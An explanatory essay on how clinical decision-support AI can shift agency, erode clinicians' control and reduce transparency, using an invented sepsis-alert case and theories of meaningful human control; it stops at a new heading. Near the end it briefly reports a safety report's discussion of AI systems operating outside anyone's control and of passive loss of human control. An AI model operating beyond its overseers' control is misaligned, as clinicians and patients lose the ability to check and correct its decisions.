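# How clinical decision-support AI can shift agency, erode control and reduce transparency

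## How decision-support AI enters a clinical decision

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a prediction, an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. The oldest kind uses rules that experts wrote by hand, such as one that warns a doctor who prescribes penicillin to someone with a recorded allergy to it. Newer kinds rely on machine learning, and the newest on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In nearly all of them, the software advises and a doctor or nurse makes the formal decision by signing the order.

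That arrangement can go wrong even when everyone uses the software as its makers intended. Agency can shift, so that someone or something else settles a decision that the clinician still formally makes. Control can erode, as the clinician loses the ability, opportunity or authority to judge independently and overrule the tool. Transparency can decline, so that clinicians or patients can find out less about why a decision was made and how reliable it is. A clinician can follow good advice from a tool without suffering any of these losses.

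### Forms of decision support in 2026

Risk scores are the simplest form of decision-support AI. A model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as needing intensive care. Hospitals often attach an alert to the score. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence*, summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that helps staff sort arriving patients by urgency (triage). Nurses who used it identified patients who needed critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

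Image-detection software marks a suspected tumour on a scan, or a polyp on the screen during a colonoscopy, while the doctor looks at the same image. With a language model, the doctor describes the case in prose and gets back a list of possible diagnoses with reasons. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) presents PULSE, which combines a medically tuned language model with a search of the scientific literature.

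Agents go further by using software tools to carry out a series of steps. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It retrieves the guidelines, assesses the risk of bleeding, checks for drug interactions and recommends a monitoring schedule. Some experimental agents also prepare orders. Decision2Care, described in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026), proposes drug orders in emergency care and attaches a probability to every option at each step, so that a reviewer can see how close the alternatives came to being chosen.

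Dinc and Ardic consider the line between recommending and executing critical. They report that current agents mostly do preparatory work and that many need a clinician's explicit approval for high-impact actions. But an agent may still shape the decision a clinician approves. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, notes that agents inside the health record may influence decisions even when they place no orders. For example, a doctor who reads an agent's summary of a 400-page record works from what the agent selected.

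One division from medical ethics sorts all these systems by how much of the process they take over.

- A conventional system takes patient data as input and returns a statement for the clinician to consider. The clinician still gathers and interprets the evidence, weighs the output against it and decides.
- An integrative system requests and collects data itself, presents its result and writes that result into the patient's record. The clinician still decides, but on material that she did not assemble.
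- A fully automated system reaches the decision and updates the record with no clinician present at that point. People can set its limits beforehand and review its work afterwards.

The same software can move between these classes, depending on how a hospital connects it. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an agent that sorts readings from patients whom a clinic monitors at home and looks up each patient's background. The system is integrative if a nurse reviews every classification, and fully automated if the clinic acts on the classifications directly. There is some support for removing the nurse. When six clinicians classified such readings, one rated 0.8% of them as emergencies and another rated 16.0%, and the agent caught more of the emergencies than any of the six. However, the clinicians saw only isolated readings with a prepared summary, while the agent could look up whatever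 context it needed.

Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 German physicians and nurses for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*. The interviewees expected to hand over actions to AI agents while remaining responsible for them, and to spend some of the time saved checking what the agents had done.

### A sepsis alert, from patient to record

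Sepsis is a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It can kill within hours and early treatment matters, so it is a natural target for prediction. The following case is invented, and real sepsis tools differ from it in detail.

A 68-year-old woman is recovering from bowel surgery. At 2:10 a.m. a nurse enters her temperature (38.1 °C), pulse and blood pressure. The software combines these with yesterday's blood results and outputs a score of 0.63 out of 1. The hospital's threshold is 0.60, so an alert reading "High risk of sepsis" opens on the nurse's screen. The nurse thinks the patient looks well, but the protocol requires a call to the doctor within fifteen minutes. The doctor, who is covering four wards, opens the record and finds a prepared set of orders with blood cultures, fluids and a broad-spectrum antibiotic already ticked. She can accept them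 with one click, but to override the alert she must pick a reason from a list and type a comment. She suspects that pain explains the patient's pulse and that the mild fever is a normal after-effect of surgery. She accepts the orders anyway, and the record now reads "suspected sepsis, antibiotics started" above her name.

| Step | Who set it | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Patient data | The developer chose the inputs; the hospital sets how often nurses measure | Transparency: pain is not an input, and nothing on the screen reveals the omission |
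| Score | The developer | Transparency: the doctor cannot see how well the model performs on patients fresh from surgery |
| Threshold | A hospital committee | Agency: the committee settled months ago which patients count as urgent |
| Alert | The developer and the hospital | Agency: the wording frames the case before anyone examines the patient |
| Nurse's call | The hospital, by protocol | Control: the nurse's own impression cannot stop the process |
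| Doctor's review | The doctor, within the hospital's staffing | Control: she has the authority to disagree but little time to find out whether she should |
| Order | The hospital designed the form; the doctor signs | Agency: accepting is easier than declining |
| Record | The software drafts; the doctor signs | Transparency: the morning team cannot tell that the suspicion began with an alert |

Nobody in this story has broken a rule, and most of the choices are easy to defend. The threshold is the least visible of them. Suppose that 1,000 patients pass through the ward and 50 develop sepsis. At a threshold of 0.60, the software flags 200 patients, 40 of whom have sepsis, so one alert in five is correct and ten cases go unflagged. After one of those ten patients dies, the committee lowers the threshold to 0.40. The software now flags 450 patients, 45 of whom have sepsis. It detects five more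 cases but raises 245 more false alarms, and only one alert in ten is correct. The doctor on the night shift sees the same window with the same words as before, so unless somebody tells her, she has no way to know that she should give an alert half as much weight.

Whether agency has shifted depends on what the doctor does with the alert. One doctor walks to the bedside, finds the abdomen rigid and orders the antibiotic. She weighed the alert with other information, much as she would a laboratory result. A colleague orders the same antibiotic from his desk because the alert fired, so the committee's threshold has in effect determined the treatment. The two orders look identical in the record, which makes a shift of agency hard to detect from hospital data alone.

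### How the failures differ and feed one another

Automation bias and deskilling are common causes of these failures. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, including when the advice is wrong. It can shift agency, but so can a protocol that obliges a doctor to start treatment despite strong doubts. Deskilling is a decline in a clinician's unassisted performance caused by working with a tool. It erodes control by weakening the clinician's ability to judge independently, though understaffing can also erode control without affecting that ability.

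Each failure can occur without the others. A doctor who cannot tell how a score was produced may ignore it and decide from her own examination, so transparency is poor but agency has not shifted. A hospital may post a simple scoring rule on the wall and require staff to follow it exactly. Everyone can see how the rule works, but its designers determine the decisions. Or a doctor may understand an alert, disagree with it and find that only an absent consultant can cancel the order. She has not deferred to the system, but she has lost control. These differences matter in practice because a better explanation on the screen would not help the last doctor.

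The failures can also reinforce one another. A clinician who cannot see the grounds for a recommendation cannot easily tell whether it is sound, and if the tool is usually right, it makes sense to defer to it. Clinicians who defer more get less practice, which leaves them with weaker independent grounds for doubt, so they defer again. Transparency also suffers when clinicians stop overriding a tool, because the hospital loses one of its few sources of information about where the tool fails. This loop is an inference from separate links, each of which needs its own evidence. A hospital can interrupt it, for example by having clinicians record their own judgement before they see the software's output.

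The experiments with PULSE suggest that doctors would be most drawn to rely on AI for rare diseases, where they have the most to gain from its advice and the least knowledge to check it. Huang and colleagues found that physicians became less accurate as diseases became rarer, while the agent's accuracy held steady. Physicians who worked with the agent corrected some of their initial errors and considered more possibilities, but the collaboration also brought a risk of automation bias.

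Hospital leaders disagree about how much the loss of practice matters. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, quotes Eric Poon, chief health information officer at Duke Health: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade of The MetroHealth System, himself a surgeon, answered that he once feared surgeons trained on keyhole and robotic methods would be unable to open an abdomen when something went wrong, but over the years the newer methods became good enough to deal with many of those complications. The comparison is fair but only partly applies to AI, because a surgeon generally notices a complication, whereas a doctor who has accepted a wrong diagnosis may get no signal until the patient deteriorates. Philosophers use the term meaningful human control when discussing the underlying question of how much a person must still be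 able to do to remain responsible for a decision, and some analyse it into two conditions called tracking and tracing.

### How good current models are at diagnosis

Clinicians have good reason to be tempted by decision-support AI. In April 2026, *Science* published a comparison by researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Smithsonian Magazine reports that they gave OpenAI's o1-preview and two doctors the written records of 76 emergency patients at three stages of care, and that the model outperformed the doctors. The preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, dates from December 2024, and developers have released much stronger models since.

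In October 2026, *Science* published results for Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a system in which several simulated doctors propose diagnoses, debate them and choose tests, taking cost into account. The Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) says the system was right on 83% of 304 very difficult published cases. Generalist doctors were right on 22% unaided and 36% with textbooks and internet search. The gap was narrower on data from American emergency admissions, with 80% for the system and 47% for doctors. No specialists took part. In a real hospital, specialists or a team would handle cases as hard as those 304, so the larger gap overstates the system's advantage over ordinary care. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess.

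Agents that must collect the evidence themselves also do well. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested MIRA, an agent that questions the patient, orders tests, prescribes drugs and arranges admissions inside an isolated copy of a health-record system. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 emergency cases covering eight diseases, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians under the same conditions. The patients were simulations built from real discharge notes, so their answers were tidier than those of frightened people. MIRA's accuracy also varied between common conditions. Across all 574 cases, it diagnosed 98.6% of appendicitis cases but 72.4% of pneumonia cases.

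Accuracy also varies with the stage of the work. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 language models on 29 standard cases. The models did worst at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain the symptoms, and better at the final diagnosis and at management. Those models are older than today's best, but the pattern still matters when doctors defer to a model, because a doctor who takes her list of possible conditions from it may never look for one it left out.

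Missed emergencies are the most harmful errors, and AI's advantage over physicians is less clear there. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026) tested language-model agents and four attending emergency physicians on records of real chest-pain patients. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, was correct in 57.0% of cases, compared with 36.8% for the physicians, and spent far less on tests. But it missed 24.8% of the time-critical diagnoses, which the paper treats as comparable to the physicians' 33.6%. The physicians also varied widely. One missed half of the dangerous conditions. Another missed 26.1%, while the agent missed 43.5% on the same patients.

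## What it takes for a clinician to be in control

The doctor in the sepsis example signed the order and could have refused, so in one sense she controlled the treatment. But "control" has at least two other meanings, and a clinician can have formal authority over the final decision without having control in either of those senses.

In another invented case, a dermatologist supervises software that sorts referrals for suspicious moles into urgent and routine. Every afternoon she receives a list of 80 referrals with a proposed category beside each name, and no patient gets an appointment until she approves the list.

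On Monday she is running late and clicks "approve all". She has the last word, because she could have changed any entry, but the patients get the same appointments they would have got without her. On Tuesday she worries that she will look careless if she never changes anything, so she moves five patients to urgent more or less at random. She makes a difference to the outcome, but not because of anything about the five moles. On Wednesday she reads all 80 letters and agrees with the software every time. The list is the same as if she had clicked "approve all", but her decisions respond to the right reasons, because if one letter had mentioned bleeding, she would have moved that patient up.

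A clinician protects patients by responding to the right reasons, but this is hard to observe because it depends on what would have happened if the facts had been different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain why weaker kinds of control are not enough. A person can be present but have too little information or too few options to do anything useful, as when their job is just to press a button whenever a light comes on. Someone whose actions do change the outcome may still be unable to respond well under the circumstances, or may misjudge what the system can do.

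### Tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36, and note that it still has no universally accepted definition. Its purpose is clearer. According to Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, the phrase should refer to the kind of control that prevents responsibility gaps, situations in which no one is responsible for what a system does.

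Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers then at Delft University of Technology, wanted to define the phrase precisely enough for engineers to use it in design. They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory of responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action when she has "guidance control" over it, which requires two things.

- **Responsiveness to reasons.** If she had a strong reason to act differently, the process behind her decision would recognise it and lead her to act on it, across a reasonably wide range of circumstances. A man with agoraphobia may know that he should go out and help someone in the street and still be unable to leave the house. His process fails this test.
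- **Ownership.** She must have taken responsibility for the process, which means seeing that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for them. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has chosen to rely on the coin and cannot blame it for the result.

Fischer and Ravizza were describing a process in one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to processes that people and machines carry out together. On a hospital ward, the process that leads to a treatment might involve a doctor, an alert, a protocol and an order form. Both requirements then apply to the whole arrangement.

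Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, however many layers of software lie between those people and the effects. The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a true belief counts as knowledge only if it tracks the fact it is about. This means that the person would not believe it if the fact did not hold, and would believe it if the fact did hold. A thermometer tracks the temperature of a room in much the same way. A system under meaningful human control must track both the relevant facts and what the people using it have reason to do about them.

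A system can give correct answers without tracking. One image classifier performed very well at telling photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It relied on the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Ownership becomes the tracing condition. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but his responsibility traces back to when he chose to drink, knowing that he would drive. With complex technology, responsibility may trace to someone else. A pilot should check beforehand that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system will let him do his duty in an emergency. If he doesn't, he may be responsible for a crash that he could no longer prevent when it happened. If he did everything he should have and the designers had misunderstood their own system, the responsibility traces to them. *Epistemic Justice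 as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) applies the condition to medicine, requiring that at least one person, and ideally more, understand the system's real capabilities and be aware of their own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

Hospitals and regulators often promise a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can intervene somewhere in an automated process. Having such a person does not guarantee either condition. The dermatologist was in the loop on Monday, but her judgement had no effect on the appointments, and she learned nothing from clicking the button about where the software goes wrong. A system can even meet both conditions with nobody supervising at the moment of decision. Under the 2018 account, it can track the reasons of designers, managers or legislators instead of the operator's, as long as someone among them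 understands the system and accepts responsibility. Control is necessary for a good system but not sufficient, since under the same account a system can be fully under human control and still pursue bad goals.

### The two conditions on a hospital ward

One can test for tracking by changing a relevant fact and asking whether the treatment would change with it. The table shows this test applied to the sepsis alert.

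| Relevant fact | How it can affect the treatment | What can get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's blood pressure is falling | Through the software, which uses it as an input | Nurses measure too rarely |
| Pain explains the fast pulse | Only through a nurse or doctor, because the software has no input for pain | The doctor has no time to examine the patient, and the form makes refusal slower than acceptance |
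| The patient does not want further intensive treatment | Only through a conversation or a note in the record | The orders are ready before anyone talks to her |

The tracking condition applies to the ward as a whole, so the ward can meet it even though the software has no input for pain, as long as the doctor can find out about the pain and act on it. A hospital could therefore improve tracking without changing the software, for instance by giving her fewer wards to cover at night.

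A failure of tracking may not show up in accuracy figures. Suppose that software for chest X-rays has learned to associate images from portable scanners with pneumonia, because staff use those scanners for patients who are too ill to move. The software will do well in any hospital that does the same. If a hospital starts using portable scanners for everyone, the software will flag healthy people.

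The tracing condition depends on what individual people know and what responsibility they accept. Suppose the developer knows how poorly the sepsis score performs after surgery but regards the tool as only advice, for which the doctor bears all responsibility. The doctor accepts that responsibility, but nobody has told her that the new threshold halved the chance that an alert is correct. The committee knows about the threshold but thinks of it as a technical setting. Together, these people have the knowledge and sense of responsibility that the condition requires, but the condition fails because no single person has both.

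### Four things that shift together

The tracking and tracing conditions came from outside medicine, but medical ethicists have also started from the clinic and asked what AI changes there. One argument is that AI changes four things at once: whether the people involved have grounds for trust, how much they can find out about a recommendation, who is really making the decision, and who is responsible for it.

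A clinician often cannot tell why a system produced a particular output, and her patient, who has neither medical nor technical training, is even less able to. Yet they are supposed to decide together, so both rely on evidence that neither can fully assess. This makes it harder to say who is guiding the decision and less fair to hold the clinician fully responsible for it. If it is unclear who will be held responsible for harm, patients have less reason to trust decisions made this way.

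Because of these links, fixing one thing can cause problems with another. For example, a hospital might make the clinician formally responsible for every decision she signs. But as systems draw on more data than any person could review, a conscientious clinician has to choose between vouching for an output she cannot check and giving up a tool that may help her patients. The argument is conceptual, so it shows how the four things can affect one another but not how often they do.

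According to the same line of thought, people must keep authority over important clinical choices, and meaningful human control has three parts: legal arrangements for accountability, patients' control over their own data, and the clinician's authority to depart from the system's recommendations. The argument includes no way to tell whether a given clinician has that authority in practice.

Most of the health literature is vaguer still. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, searched five databases and an existing collection of ethics guidelines for works on health that used the phrase "meaningful human control". They found 42 and coded 168 passages from them, checking each for who makes control possible, who exercises it, when, for what purpose and so on. Each of these details was missing from between 103 and 161 of the passages. Twenty-eight of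 the works devoted only one or two paragraphs to the idea.

When the passages named someone in control, they most often named clinicians (25 mentions), followed by patients (5) and designers (4). Designers were more often described as making control possible (19). Only 8 of the 42 works mentioned tracking or tracing, although those that discussed conditions for control agreed that these two were central. The search required the exact phrase "meaningful human control" and ended in September 2021, so the review missed work that discussed the same problem in other words and everything written since language models became common in medicine. Its numbers show how loosely people used the phrase, but they are weak evidence of how much thought ethicists had given to control in general.

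Hille and colleagues warn of a "labelling gap", in which a hospital or company treats "meaningful human control" as a certificate that a system is acceptable, even though a system can be under control and still be irresponsible to use. They say any account of control should cover three activities: making control possible, exercising it, and checking afterwards whether anyone had it.

### Whose reasons count

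Pozzi and Santoni de Sio find the earlier medical accounts too general to apply. The account built on law, data and clinical authority gives no concrete guidance for judging whether clinicians control a particular tool in a given use. Hille and colleagues rightly include patients among the people who should have control, but they do not specify when patients have it or explain how differences in power take it away. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio therefore return to the tracking condition and ask what prevents a relevant reason from affecting the decision.

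Their answer uses epistemic injustice, a concept the philosopher Miranda Fricker developed in 2007. It means wronging people in their capacity as knowers. One form occurs when listeners give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice, as when a doctor discounts a woman's report of pain because he believes women exaggerate. Another occurs when people lack the concepts to describe what is happening to them, as mothers with postpartum depression did before medicine recognised the condition.

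NarxCare, software used in pain management in the United States, scores patients' risk of opioid addiction or misuse. Doctors and pharmacists can see the score when they decide whether to supply a painkiller. Its inputs are not entirely public, but according to legal research cited by Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, who examine the software, they include a criminal record, a history of sexual assault and the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy. People in the countryside travel far for ordinary reasons, and seriously ill people see many doctors. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around among doctors had cancer. One hospital discharged a woman with endometriosis because of her high score and gave her no chance to explain her situation. It later emerged that her pet's medication had ended up in her record and raised the score.

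Such errors come partly from bad data, which could be corrected. But only the patient can provide some of the facts that matter for treating her pain, and a high score makes clinicians less willing to believe her. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways a patient's reasons get left out of treatment decisions.

- **Objectification.** Clinicians treat the patient as a source of data, from which they extract measurements, and do not ask for her own account.
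- **Loss of capacity.** After repeated dismissals, she loses confidence in her ability to explain her condition and becomes worse at it.
- **Self-silencing.** She could explain but decides not to, because she expects the clinician to disregard what she says.

The evidence for these effects differs in strength. The endometriosis case illustrates the first, and studies of clinicians support it. Some clinicians reported refusing to prescribe to new patients with worrying profiles unless the condition was acute and verifiable, and others reported often cutting off communication. The argument for the loss of capacity and self-silencing relies on philosophical work about other settings and on what patients would plausibly do. It includes no study that followed patients with high scores to see whether they stopped speaking up.

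Clinicians lose control in this case too. A doctor is formally free to prescribe whatever she thinks is right, but if she prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score, she risks legal liability and even her licence. A doctor who believes the patient's explanation therefore has a strong incentive to act as if she did not. Agency can shift in this way even if the doctor has not misplaced any trust in the software.

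The case also shows a difficulty in the original theory. A regulator who wants fewer opioid prescriptions could say the arrangement tracks his reasons very well. Under the 2018 account, the reasons of legislators and policy-makers can count, so it does not obviously rule this out. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio reply that in medicine particular physicians must hold control, because lawmakers cannot answer for what happens between one doctor and one patient. That seems right, but it is a moral judgement about medicine that is not part of the tracking condition, so two people could accept the condition and still disagree about whether NarxCare meets it.

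The extension to patients matters more for some tools than for others. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio say that the patient's account may play a smaller part in radiology, and that they chose pain management because it plays a large part there.

### Rival accounts

Other ethicists look for control in how people handle a recommendation once they have it. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, focus on conflicts between a doctor's diagnosis and the software's. They give the example of three breast-cancer patients. In the first case, the conflict arises because the doctor copied the treatment history wrongly. In the second, the software malfunctions, misreading the images and reporting late-stage cancer in a woman with no complaints. In both cases, the right response is to side with whichever made no error. In the third, the software detects early cancer,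 the doctor sees none, and neither has made an identifiable error, so only this conflict is a real disagreement.

For such a disagreement to be meaningful, the doctor must be able to understand how the machine reached its diagnosis, so that she can treat it as an assessment of evidence. Otherwise she faces what Kempt and colleagues call "shadow expertise", a rival opinion that puts pressure on her own but cannot be held responsible if it is wrong. She might then avoid proposing rare diagnoses, where she is more likely to compare badly with the machine. Or she might wait for the machine's diagnosis and adjust hers to match. Kempt and colleagues hold that the doctor should make the final decision and has a "prerogative to be wrong". In return, she must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable output, just as she would for dismissing a colleague's second opinion.

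This proposal gives a hospital something definite to check, but its central condition is less strict for opaque tools. Some software finds patterns in scans that no doctor can see. Kempt and colleagues argue that a doctor who deliberately ordered such an analysis should expect surprising results, and that a conflict with it can therefore count as meaningful. By that standard, choosing to use the tool largely substitutes for the understanding that the condition was meant to require.

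Salloch and Eriksen (2024) propose in *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* that patients take part in the reasoning about their care. They build on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which people who reason together are "fellow workers" who try to see the point of one another's contributions. Besides stating their preferences, as in ordinary shared decision-making, patients would help test the reasoning, which they can do without medical training. If a patient asks "Why does the computer think that, and do you agree?", the doctor has to find her own justification. In research on accountability, people reasoned in a more balanced way when they knew they would have to give reasons but did not know which kind. Salloch and Eriksen suggest that questions from patients could counter automation bias in the same way, especially if the screen shows the underlying data beside the recommendation.

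They anticipate the complaint that co-reasoning asks too much of patients, and reply that being invited to respond to reasons is different from being liable for the result. They also admit that they left the practical arrangements vague on purpose, since a screening clinic and a surgical ward need different ones. A more serious problem is that co-reasoning works best for confident patients with time to talk. The sepsis patient at 2 a.m. is in no state to question anyone, and the pain patients whom Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe have learned that speaking up does not help. Whether co-reasoning reduces automation bias needs to be tested experimentally, and the article reports no such tests.

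The most recent of these proposals, *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026), derives control from the purpose of medicine. It follows the physician-philosopher Edmund Pellegrino, who held that medicine has an "internal morality" that comes from a doctor's public promise to use her knowledge for the good of the sick. Pellegrino divided clinical judgement into three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. AI can help with the first two. The third takes practical wisdom, the ability to fit general knowledge to one person's life and values, and Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that only someone who can bear moral responsibility can exercise it. They set five requirements.

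- Clinical judgement comes first, so a risk score enters the decision as evidence and never as a verdict.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the software, and departing from its advice is as easy as accepting it.
- Clinicians can find out enough about a tool to recognise where it does not fit a patient, including its known failures and the populations in its training data.
- Patients know when AI contributes to their care, and what its purpose and limits are.
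- Clinicians choose which of the hospital's available tools to use in a given case.

These accounts conflict on two points that matter for system design. Kempt and colleagues expect a doctor to have reasons when she rejects an output. Omeljančiuk and colleagues warn that a workflow which demands justification only for disagreement, as the sepsis order form did, pushes people towards agreement. A hospital could satisfy both by asking for a short reason either way, though doctors would have to type more. The accounts of the patient's role are harder to reconcile. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio want patients to have some control over the system, whereas Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that a patient's right to consent to treatment does not extend to limiting which diagnostic tools the doctor uses. On the latter view, a patient who distrusts a risk score could refuse the treatment that follows from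 it but could not stop the doctor from using the score.

### If the tool is more accurate than the doctor

All these accounts have to answer the objection that if a tool makes better decisions than doctors do, insisting on human control harms patients. *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* (2024), an essay by two ethicists at the University of Tübingen, shows that the objection has a basis in medical ethics. A patient may make unwise choices about her own life because it is hers, but a doctor has no comparable right to treat her unwisely. Doctors have discretion so that they can respond to differences between patients that general rules cannot cover, and this discretion may justifiably shrink where something else serves that purpose better. If a tool demonstrably leads to better decisions for an individual patient, the doctor has no right to ignore it. The doctor may still reject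 a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, if she has arguments that it is wrong for that patient.

The harm human control does depends on which recommendations doctors reject. Suppose a doctor and a tool each judge whether the same 1,000 patients have a blood clot, and the tool is right 900 times and the doctor 800 times.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor right** | 750 | 50 |
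| **Doctor wrong** | 150 | 50 |

Suppose a doctor and a decision-support tool disagree about 200 patients. Always following the doctor gives 800 patients the correct answer, and always following the tool gives 900. But a doctor who can override the tool does not have to do so every time they disagree. If she overrides it for 40 of the 200 patients and is right about 30 of them, the total rises from 900 to 920. If she picks the 40 no better than at random, she is right about only 10, and the total falls to 880. For a yes-or-no question where every mistake is equally bad, her control helps patients if more than half of her overrides are correct.

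A doctor can therefore be less accurate than a tool and still improve on it, if she can tell where it is likely to be wrong. According to the Tübingen essay, she needs three things to exercise judgement over a tool: information about the tool and its output, the competence to combine that output with other knowledge, and enough freedom from institutional pressure to depart from it. Without them, her overrides are unlikely to be much better than random. Improving on the tool also becomes harder as its lead in accuracy grows, because the doctor is right in a smaller share of the disagreements. On the very difficult published cases where Microsoft's system far outscored unaided generalists, a generalist who disagreed with it would usually have been wrong.

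Omeljančiuk and colleagues reply that accuracy creates a duty to consult the tool but not to defer to it. They concede much of the objection, since they say that a clinician fails in her professional responsibility if she refuses without justification to use a tool that evidence shows to reduce error. But they distinguish the most probable answer from the right action, which depends on the patient's values. This distinction is convincing when the choice is between, say, a risky operation and a quieter last year of life. It is much less convincing when the question is whether a bone is broken, because the patient's values have no bearing on that, and a doctor who overrules a detector more accurate than she is will make more mistakes.

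Omeljančiuk and colleagues also argue that a tool that is accurate across a population may still need interpretation for the individual patient. This is true, but the doctor's interpretation also has an error rate, and she too learned from a population of earlier patients. Favouring her judgement requires evidence that she knows something relevant that the tool lacks. Sometimes she plainly does, as with the pain after surgery. Their stronger claim, that AI cannot be epistemically superior to human clinical reasoning, is hard to defend for diagnosis after the results of 2026.

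Salloch and Eriksen resist the idea that accuracy could "outweigh" control. Following O'Neill, they hold that there is no common scale for weighing principles against each other. Instead, each principle limits how the others should be interpreted, and together they can settle what no single principle could. For example, excellent consent procedures do not make up for poor treatment, and what counts as an adequate explanation depends on who needs it and why. This advice is useful for designing a service because it directs attention to arrangements that are both accurate and open to question, but it helps less when no such arrangement is available. Salloch and Eriksen concede that real decisions involve trade-offs about which reasonable people disagree, and they leave those to representative bodies within institutions.

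The tracking condition offers a better reply because it does not require a clinician to approve each decision. A tool that responds to the relevant facts more reliably than a tired doctor improves tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that greater machine autonomy is compatible with human control. A hospital could let software settle a narrow question by itself, provided the right people set its limits, understand its failures and can withdraw it. In one of the few critical passages that Hille and colleagues found, writers on surgical robots go further and argue for giving up human control in certain emergencies, for the patient's own good.

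The reply is inadequate for a tool that outperforms doctors in trials even though nobody can say what it responds to. Such a tool would fail the 2018 account's requirement that a system be demonstrably responsive to human reasons, however efficient it is. The requirement has practical value because a tool that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning, as the X-ray software did when the hospital changed its scanners. But medicine has long used treatments that worked in trials before anyone understood how, and patients would lose a real benefit if hospitals refused this tool. Repeated trials in different hospitals would reduce the worry about sudden failure, but they wouldn't make the tool easier to understand.

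At that point the defenders of control rely on different arguments. The Tübingen essay defends doctors' discretion by pointing to the limitations of AI tools as of March 2024, so its argument weakens as the tools improve. Omeljančiuk and colleagues base their defence on what a doctor owes to a patient, which would hold however accurate the tools became. But they never say how many additional errors patients should accept so that a human makes the final judgement.

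## How these failures differ from misuse

People who study automation, regulate medical devices or write about the risks of AI use the word "misuse" differently. When a doctor follows bad advice from software and a patient is harmed, people may naturally say the doctor misused the tool. Which meaning they use affects who gets the blame.

### Meanings of misuse

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, "misuse" means relying on automation too much. Parasuraman and Riley used the word this way in 1997, as one of four terms in their scheme.

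- **Use:** an operator chooses to switch automation on or off.
- **Misuse:** an operator relies on automation too much, and so monitors it poorly or makes biased decisions.
- **Disuse:** an operator neglects automation that could help, commonly because it has raised too many false alarms.
- **Abuse:** designers automate a task, or managers introduce the automation, without enough regard for how it will affect people's performance.

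Someone can misuse a tool in this sense unintentionally and without breaking a rule. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse as inadvertent. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote misuse. A manager who gives one doctor four wards makes her likely to rely on the software, so her misuse may be largely the manager's fault.

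Medical-device regulators generally count use outside the manufacturer's stated purpose as misuse. By that standard, a doctor who accepts every recommendation from an approved sepsis tool is using it properly as long as her patients are eligible, even if she no longer thinks about their cases herself. Because blame falls on users who depart from the instructions, manufacturers have a reason to write them narrowly.

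Misuse, in writing about AI risks, usually means deliberate harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists scams and blackmail under malicious use, and the gradual loss of human autonomy under systemic risks, alongside effects on the labour market. Its evidence for this loss of autonomy includes automation bias and a decline in clinicians' unaided ability to detect tumours.

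Bengio and colleagues' chapter on loss of control, which they place under malfunctions, is about AI systems that operate outside anyone's control. In a footnote, they distinguish this "active" loss of control from a "passive" kind, in which people adopt AI so widely and rely on it so much that human control weakens. The failures of clinical decision support are mostly passive, since they can occur when nobody intends harm and the software works as designed. This classification makes sense for a whole health service, but it is little help in investigating what happened to one patient.

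Some sources do not clearly separate misuse from overreliance. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *Physicians Over-Trust Faulty AI Recommendations in Clinical Decision-Making*, about a Spanish study of more than 200 doctors. An AI-generated note on the entry describes the danger as "AI misuse or overreliance". A reader cannot tell from that phrase whether the doctors broke a rule or trusted a tool they had been told to use.

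### Causes away from the bedside

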